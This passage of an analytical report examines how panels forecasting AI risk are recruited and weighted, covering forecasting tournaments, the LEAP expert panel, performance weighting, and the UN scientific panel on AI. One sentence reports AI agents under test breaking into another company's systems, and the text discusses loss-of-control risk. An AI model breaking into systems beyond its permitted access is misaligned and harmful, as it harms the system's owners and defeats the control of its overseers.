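|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all four, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by perhaps three to one.

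The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

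Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain over five times as large as the gap between groups. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so recruiting tournament participants instead made an even larger difference.

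Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which such formulas predict well.

Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk, although the institute had hoped it would show whose long-term estimates to trust. An organiser who kept only the most accurate quarter of participants would have had no clear reason to expect a higher or lower estimate of AI risk.

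### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

The institute then tried a more concentrated debate with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The gap is far wider than in the tournament because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, so it doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters typically differ.

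The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The event that would have raised the concerned group's estimate most would also have raised the sceptics' estimate, from about 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave that event only about a 1% chance of happening, so this path contributed about 0.01 percentage points (1% of 1%) to their estimate, or about a tenth of the total.

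The groups were much closer when they estimated the chance that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause human extinction or one of several other very bad outcomes, such as halving the population and greatly reducing people's wellbeing. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Karger concludes that both groups are worried about AI but disagree about when the danger will arrive. That seems partly right, but the longer period can't fully explain why the estimates were closer, because this question also covered more outcomes than the earlier one.

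A panel's main finding could therefore depend as much on the period its questions cover as on its members. An organiser who asked these 22 people about 2100 would report two irreconcilable camps, but would report near-consensus if the question covered the next thousand years.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

With the institute's monthly panel, LEAP, researchers can compare how different professions answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues drew up separate lists of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. For example, they found computer scientists through citations and highly rated conference papers, and policy researchers through think tank staff. They chose the most cited computer scientists within each age band so that older researchers would not take all the places.

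| Recruited as | On the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Invited experts could also recommend others, which led to another 172 invitations. The team sorted all 339 participants by current job into 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 76 people in industry and 119 in policy. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts.

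The people who joined differed from those on the original invitation lists in two ways that might affect their views of AI. Of those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a broad category that included anyone whose work focused on AI safety, compared with 14% of those on the lists. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of those who joined and 18% of the lists. Murphy and colleagues' main results barely changed when they gave less weight to the effective altruism group and more to laboratory staff, which suggests that these two differences mattered little.

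Members of the four professions gave very similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on 68 forecasts, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed statistically significant differences, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

The team warns that real differences can go undetected in small groups, but the number of significant results suggests a limit on how large those differences are. With about 60 people in each group, a true gap of a fifth of a standard deviation would be significant about 20% of the time. If gaps of that size were typical, around 80 results should have been significant, rather than 32. This estimate is rough because the same people answered many related questions.

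Superforecasters differed from the experts a little more. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts, and the superforecasters expected less progress on most of the rest. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. Superforecasters were more optimistic about medicines, expecting drugs discovered with AI to account for 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts.

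### An early result and a later update

Groups can agree and still be wrong. In 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. The median expert forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

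One way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. The median expert's 10% for 2027 scores 0.81. A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less, which scores at least 0.94. The most confident tenth gave at least 44.5%, which scores at most 0.31.

Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so one result can't prove the panel wrong. But the error is in the same direction as the 2022 errors on AI benchmarks. A different mix of professions would not have helped much, because all four expert groups, the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and the useful disagreement was between individuals.

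The panel has since raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from the first survey about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

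On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. The median superforecaster thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Both groups thought there was an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning affordable AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, would arrive this century. If it does, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. Since that no longer always holds, an organiser can't count on superforecasters to lower a panel's estimate of progress.

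Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. The median expert forecast was that AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so both medians will probably prove too low.

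### Why professions agree here but not elsewhere

Some of the contrast with opinion surveys arises because the researchers compared different groups. Academics and industry researchers also gave the same median probability of extinction in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Opinion surveys found the largest gaps between AI safety researchers and everyone else, and between men and women. Each of LEAP's four professions contains a mix of these groups, so comparing professions would tend to miss such gaps.

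The type of question probably matters more. LEAP's questions are about measurable outcomes, and panellists receive background information and, where possible, past figures before they answer. An economist and an engineer who see the same figures are likely to make fairly similar forecasts. The prizes for accuracy may also discourage people from using a forecast to make a point.

People can also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about its consequences. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, according to a passage from the report quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and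 much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve.

The gaps between experts and superforecasters were sometimes wider on the few opinion questions in LEAP's 2026 survey. About 68% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters. This supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because the superforecasters' percentages appear to come from a group of only 53 people.

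These explanations suggest that LEAP's main finding applies to forecasts of capability and adoption, which made up most of its first three surveys. Profession may still affect judgements about catastrophe or about which risks deserve priority.

### The panel as its own judge

One of LEAP's best-known results came from a confusing question. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match when that date came. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

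Yarrow Bouchard objected on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, to use Bouchard's example, doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, but the share she thinks most likely is 10%, and her probability of rapid progress is 20%. She could reasonably write down any of the three, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

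The outcome being forecast also depended on who was on the panel. Suppose the institute replaced some members with people who were harder to impress, so that only half the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and nobody would otherwise. The same panellist's forecast of the share choosing "rapid" would fall from 24% to 10%, even though her view of AI had not changed. She would also need to guess who will still be on the panel in 2030. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third.

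One of the report's authors defended the design in a reply under Bouchard's post, arguing that reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and that a vote gives the institute a definite answer it can use to reward accurate forecasters. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it does not justify reporting a predicted vote as a probability. By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both its report and its forum announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It is still impossible to know which question each person thought they were answering.

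Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious and that respondents had no option for less progress. This could have made rapid progress seem more plausible by comparison. The author replied that "best matching" would include anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. In mathematics, AI has since surpassed that scenario, which described AI that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. The objection to the design still stands, because nobody knew in 2025 that this would happen.

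The 2026 question on artificial general intelligence was worded more clearly. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. The answer still depends on who those panellists are.

### Recruiting economists by rule

Karger and colleagues (2026) documented their recruitment thoroughly. Economists needed a doctorate, a job with an organisation based in a developed country, and either a minimum number of citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. The minimum was 300 citations for specialists in AI or in growth and technology, and normally 1,000 for "well-known" economists, a group that also included Nobel laureates and senior government officials.

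The team found AI specialists partly by ranking authors by citations. It divided each paper's citations by the paper's age, so that recent work could compete with older work, and added up the results for each author. It also listed speakers and participants at events since 2022 whose names contained keywords such as "automation" and "productivity". The team searched for events run by the five leading AI companies as well, but only OpenAI had held any.

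In industry, the team set quotas for each company. Using two separate rankings, it first invited 10 people from each of the five highest-ranked developers and six from each of the next ten, and later raised these numbers. One company got 65 invitations instead of the maximum of 50 because of a clerical error. The team also used an AI agent to search the web and check whether people met the criteria, and admits that the version used before invitations were sent may have made mistakes.

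All these rules determined who was invited, but not who accepted. Only 26% of the 69 economists in the final sample had worked for more than 20 years, compared with 57% of the people on the lists, and 35% lived in North America, compared with 55%. The team reweighted the economists on these two traits, and the largest weight was about 13 times the smallest.

The table shows the effect on the economists' median forecasts for 2050, next to those of the study's AI industry and policy professionals. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

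| Forecast for 2050 | Economists, unweighted | Economists, reweighted | AI professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual growth after rapid AI progress | 4.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour-force participation | 60.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Participation after rapid AI progress | 58.0% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

These changes, which Karger and colleagues call small to moderate, are well within the experts' own ranges of uncertainty. Reweighting didn't consistently make the economists' forecasts more or less dramatic, but it matters more when comparing economists with AI professionals. In the forecasts for rapid AI progress, it widened the gap between the two groups on growth from 1.3 to 1.8 points and narrowed the gap on participation from four points to one. Much of the original four-point gap, in which economists expected fewer people to leave the workforce,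 may therefore have come from which economists replied.

The adjustment also did not correct for other differences. Economists with at least 10,000 citations, for example, made up 26% of the lists but 10% of the sample. The sample was too small for the team to use more variables, and the team had not yet reweighted the AI professionals.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

The best-known method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

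For each test question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least as far from this pattern. The organisers then calculate:

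weight = calibration score × information score

Experts get a higher information score for narrower ranges, because anyone can avoid surprises by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The calibration score falls steeply as an expert's calibration worsens. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 scores 0.10. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges miss half the true values, scores about 0.0001 and would have almost no influence, however famous they were. One or two experts can therefore determine the panel's answer.

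Performance weights should be tested on questions that weren't used to set them, because they will naturally look good on the ones that were. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and checking them on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. They did so by producing much narrower ranges, while equal weights did better on calibration alone. Performance weighting therefore seems worthwhile when there are enough good test questions, although not every measure improves.

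Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy works only if that accuracy lasts. Superforecasters kept their lead over several years of geopolitical tournaments. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports that social scientists did less well. In two tournaments, teams predicted monthly changes in 12 American social trends, such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or 802 members of the public. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second. Teams did better on subjects in which they had scientific expertise, which is a reason to match experts to questions even when expertise in general brings little benefit.

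Suitable test questions for distant AI risks are hard to find. Many questions cover benchmarks, investment and electricity use, but skill at these may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, there was no sign that accurate forecasters held different views on existential risk from the others. Rewarding short-term accuracy alone may also soon favour machines over people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions.

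Another option is to reward people for predicting what other panellists will say. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. But this method scores people against the other panellists' answers, so a panel with different members could reward different people.

Even waiting until 2100 would not help much in judging which group was more accurate. If no AI catastrophe has happened by then, the superforecasters' 2.1% will look only slightly better than the experts' 12%. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 97.9% and the experts gave it 88%, so the result would favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1. Favouring them by 20 to 1 would take nearly thirty independent questions of the same kind, all ending without a catastrophe.

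## Appointed policy panels with places shared out by country, gender and discipline

Governments that want advice on AI risk can't wait until 2100 to learn which forecasters were right, and they need the advice to be accepted by others. Many therefore appoint a panel and divide its places among countries, disciplines, and men and women. The most prominent example is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026.

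### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly (2025) asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. He had to choose them for "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees. The Assembly ruled out UN employees and allowed at most two members of any one nationality or affiliation.

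The limit of two is the only numerical requirement. The Secretary-General had to decide how much balance was enough and how much expertise, if any, to give up for it.

Governments disagreed about their own role in nominating experts. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to be more involved, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) provided for due consideration of nominations from states "and other nominations". The final text mentions only nominations from states, although anyone could apply.

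The call was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to fill in a form in English and send a CV of at most three pages. The work is unpaid, which favours people whose employers will let them spend time on it.

According to the panel's FAQ, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, which is about 65 for each place. The Secretary-General said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that three UN bodies had reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three also provide staff for the panel's secretariat.

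The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

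Ukraine objected to one expert, who was nominated by Russia and has a management post at a state-owned bank. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39.

The American complaint about transparency seems partly fair. The criteria and the number of applicants are public, but they don't show how reviewers scored people, or whether a candidate with a government's backing ever beat a stronger one without it.

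### Who got the places

The first table sorts the members by the UN's regional groups, using the nationalities listed in *Panel Members* by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. "Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

| Regional group | Members | Women | Share of the panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
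| Africa | 8 | 5 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 3 | 25% | 28% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 8% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 10% | 17% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 7 | 38% | 15% |

The second table sorts them by main post and main field, based on their official biographies. Some people fit more than one category. Silvio Savarese, for example, is both Salesforce's chief scientist and a Stanford professor, and several of the computer scientists study AI's effects on society.

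| Main post | Members | Main field | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | Computing and AI | 32 |
| Company | 7 | Ethics, governance, media or children's rights | 4 |
| Public research body | 3 | Physics | 2 |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 | Medicine | 1 |
| Not stated | 2 | Economics | 1 |

The UN panel is far more even by gender and nationality than the one in the MIT Delphi study, whose members were mostly men and mostly from North America or Europe. Of the UN panel's members, 53% are men and 38% are North American or European. Western countries' share of the seats is still more than twice their share of UN member states, so "geographical balance" evidently didn't mean an equal chance for every country.

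The panel is much less balanced by discipline. Four in five members work mainly in computing and AI. Economics is one of the seven areas the panel covers, but only one member, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, is an economist by background.

The nationality figures also make the panel look more spread out than it is. Only two members are listed as Americans, but eight hold posts at universities in the United States, and three more work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Four of the eight Africans are professors in Europe or North America. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most the rules allow.

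Dual citizenship can also complicate the limit. Maria Ressa, one of the two co-chairs, is listed under the Philippines but is also an American citizen, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*. If the UN had counted every citizenship, the United States would have exceeded the limit.

### What a limit of two does to large and small countries

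The limit means no country can have more than 5% of the seats. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). If seats were shared out in proportion to those numbers, the United States would have 22, China 13 and the rest of the world five. Instead, the United States and China have two each, and the rest of the world has 36.

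Counting models is a crude way to estimate how many experts a country has, and many of the people who build them in America come from elsewhere. But allocating seats by country clearly affects an individual's chances. If one country has 10,000 qualified experts and two seats, and another has 50 experts and one seat, an expert from the second country is 100 times as likely to get a place.

The limit on seats per country reduces the influence of views that happen to be popular in one country. Suppose experts from one large country put a risk 20 percentage points higher than everyone else does. They would raise the panel's average by 11 points if they held 22 of the 40 seats, but by only one point if they held two. However, if those experts are right, perhaps because they have worked on the most advanced systems, the capped panel's average will be 19 points too low.

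The limit need not lower the quality of the members much. Suppose that the ability of the 2,600 applicants follows a bell curve and that reviewers can measure it perfectly. The best 40 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the typical applicant. If the applicants came in equal numbers from 37 countries, and reviewers took only the best person from each, the average would fall to about 2.4, a difference that reviewers working from three-page CVs could hardly notice.

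Sharing out places by country lowers thequality of a panel more when a country has few applicants. The best of five people from the same bell curve would average only 1.2 standard deviations above the typical applicant. So whether the open call reaches enough good candidates in small countries matters much more than whether the rules stop a third American from joining.

Most countries with few AI researchers still have no seat despite the limit. The members come from 37 countries, so 156 UN member states have no member. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with around 50,000 people, has half as many members as the United States, while Indonesia, with more than 280 million, has none.

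### Which risks the first report put first

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The members had met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. They did not rank risks or estimate probabilities, so the only clues to their priorities are the order of the subjects and the space they gave each one.

The summary of risks begins with harms that are already happening. AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes come first, followed by chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, true or not, which the panel links to several deaths. Persuasion and misinformation come next, then cyberattacks. The panel then turns to possible catastrophes, such as novices using AI for attacks or people losing control of highly autonomous systems. The concentration of AI in a few companies and countries comes last, but three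 of the report's eight main findings are about who builds AI and who gets left behind.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) read the panel's preliminary report differently. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they argue that the panel emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk, gave "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities of existing systems, and so mirrored the research interests of some of its most prominent members. This seems overstated, given the order of the report's summary and its attention to inequality. Their stronger complaint is that the panel didn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because of the evidence or because of who the members are.

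The panel's membership seems to have influenced its report. A full-page explanation of why chatbots produce fluent but false text is adapted from an article that one member, Bernhard Schölkopf, co-wrote. Some of the evidence on neglected languages comes from papers by two others, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai. Children's rights, in which another member, Sonia Livingstone, specialises, feature in one of the eight main findings. The UN presumably chose these people for their expertise, so none of this is improper. But a different 40 members would probably have brought different papers and perhaps different priorities.

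Events can also change a panel's priorities. In July, the panel suggested the environment, child safety and governance as subjects for shorter briefs. Its first brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), covered loss of control instead, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### A report with a different kind of panel

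*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) came out five months before the UN panel's assessment. It summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI and draws on the work of more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel, but they did not choose the writers, who had full discretion over the content.

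The subjects differ as one might expect from the two memberships. The Safety Report concentrates on the capabilities of general-purpose AI, emerging risks and how to manage them. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society. The UN panel covers many of the same dangers but says much more about languages, children's rights, farming and countries that can't build their own systems.

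The panel's wider membership does not explain all of this. The Assembly told the UN panel to assess opportunities and impacts as well as risks, so any experts given that task would have had to discuss farming and schools. The UN panel could also discuss an AI model that discovered many unknown software flaws in April, after the Safety Report had appeared in February.

The two groups also share a leader, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, for example for the point that policymakers must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

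Isolating the effect of membership would require something like an experiment. An organiser could divide a pool of qualified people into several panels, some balanced by country and some not, and give each the same question, evidence and deadline. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, and a government that wants one report is unlikely to pay for several panels.

### Ties to companies and their funders

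Balancing a panel by country and gender does not stop its members from depending on the same sources of money. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, which have an obvious interest in its conclusions.

Funding can create less visible ties. On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Byline Times, a British news organisation, reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel had published its brief on the incident involving OpenAI's agents four days before Ahmed's report.

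A tie to a funder doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, and it isn't obvious how such a tie would influence findings. A donor with money in an AI company may prefer mild conclusions, but one who fears that humans will lose control of AI may support researchers who share that fear, and the same donor could do both. Readers need to know about the ties to judge whether they affected the findings.

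Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the panel's FAQ. But the preliminary report contains no declarations from individual members. It does name the panel's donors, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues object that it omits how much each gave and on what conditions, though they stress that this is not evidence of capture.

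Other scientific bodies vary in how publicly they handle declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel adopt the most public of these approaches, along with rules on when members should step aside.

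Their own article shows how common such ties are. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the bottom of the page, so readers can judge how much they matter.

Requiring members to step aside from particular topics seems better than banning everyone with ties to industry. A ban would be simpler, but companies fund so much AI research that it would exclude many researchers, including people who have worked on the most advanced systems. If all seven members with main posts at companies sat out a discussion of company liability, 33 people would remain. Members whose universities or institutes receive money from the same companies might have to sit out too, and nobody can work out how many without the declarations.

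### The case for sharing out places

People in countries that build no advanced AI are still affected by it. According to the preliminary report, most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. If experts from two or three countries decided which dangers deserved the world's attention, people elsewhere could reasonably question their right to do so.

A fair spread of countries matters on this panel because its members choose which risks to discuss as well as estimating quantities. By their own account, they covered only "some of the most pressing" risks, and that choice, like any ranking of concerns, depends partly on whose losses seem most important. If the panel only estimated quantities, there would be a convincing case for picking the best scientists regardless of country, since it is a scientific panel and the Assembly has told it not to prescribe policy.

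Members from more places may also notice things that others miss. The preliminary report describes translation software that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and told patients they had been given "intravenous insecticides" instead of antibiotics. It also mentions that AI scams in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not cover. The Tigrinya research was already public, so a panel of Canadians could have cited it. They would just have been less likely to go looking. (Whether experts from different countries also judge the size of a risk differently depends a lot on the question.)

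Sharing out places by country may also make a panel more acceptable to governments. At the vote, Uruguay spoke of "fair inclusion" on behalf of the main bloc of developing countries, Iran said that developing countries must be heard, and Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list. A panel made up mainly of Americans would presumably have found it harder to win 117 votes.

But places on a panel don't always win a government's support. The United States got as many members as the rules allow and still voted against the panel, because it objected to the UN doing this work at all. Its opposition matters more than that of most of the 193 member states, since the preliminary report estimates that 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States. Sharing out places can reassure governments that feared exclusion, but it does much less to satisfy a government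 that dislikes the whole institution.

### The case against, and some replies

The panel has 40 members and seven areas to cover, which averages fewer than six members per area if each works on only one. A place used to add another country can't be reserved for, say, a second economist. On a narrow question, such as whether AI makes it easier to engineer a virus, the panel may have nobody who has spent years on the subject.

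Supporters can answer that the panel's job is to summarise research, not to produce it, and that it can form working groups and consult outsiders. This largely meets the objection if the members know whom to ask. Otherwise, they will probably consult people from their own networks. The Safety Report addressed this by using far more writers, which brings in more specialists but takes more coordination.

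A limit on members per nationality can also conflict less with a requirement for broad expertise than it seems to. The UN could have kept the same 37 countries and looked for more economists, lawyers and doctors within them. The panel's shortage of these people probably has more to do with how applicants and reviewers understood "AI expertise" than with the limit of two members per nationality.

Political nomination is a more serious worry. A government may nominate someone for loyalty rather than knowledge, and an expert who works for a state body may find it hard to criticise the state. Members promise not to take instructions from governments, but outsiders can't easily check whether they keep that promise. Ukraine's complaint about Russia's nominee shows how a single doubtful appointment can reduce the trust that a panel's balance was meant to build.

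Oweke argues that excluding governments completely can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers, while too much government involvement damages the findings' credibility. One way to address both problems is to separate the advisory role from the scientific work. Before the Assembly settled the rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a committee of experts alongside a separate advisory council. The Safety Report has a roughly similar structure, with government-nominated advisers and independent writers.

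The IPCC has faced the same problem since 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments selects them, looking for a range of expertise, regions and genders. The authors assess the evidence and write the reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the result. But an assessment takes six or seven years, and Oweke writes that the approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

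AI changes too quickly for a seven-year reporting cycle, and the UN panel avoids one by reporting every year without government approval. According to its FAQ, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The choice of members therefore matters more, because no later government review will correct for bias in the group. Governments also have less reason to feel bound by the findings.

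The IPCC's experience also suggests that a panel can have a good mix of nationalities but a narrow range of backgrounds. Corbera and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 assessment of ways to limit climate change. American and British institutions dominated their training, and a small number of them regularly wrote papers together. An organiser who wants members with different habits of thought should therefore consider where they studied and whom they publish with, as well as their nationality.

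A member with an unusual perspective still needs a way to be heard. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point, but the report doesn't record who disagreed about what. If the member from Uganda thought the panel had underrated some danger and the other 39 members did not, readers of the report would not know. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing competing views and the reasons for them. This would take little effort and would let governments see what they gained by appointing people from 37 countries.
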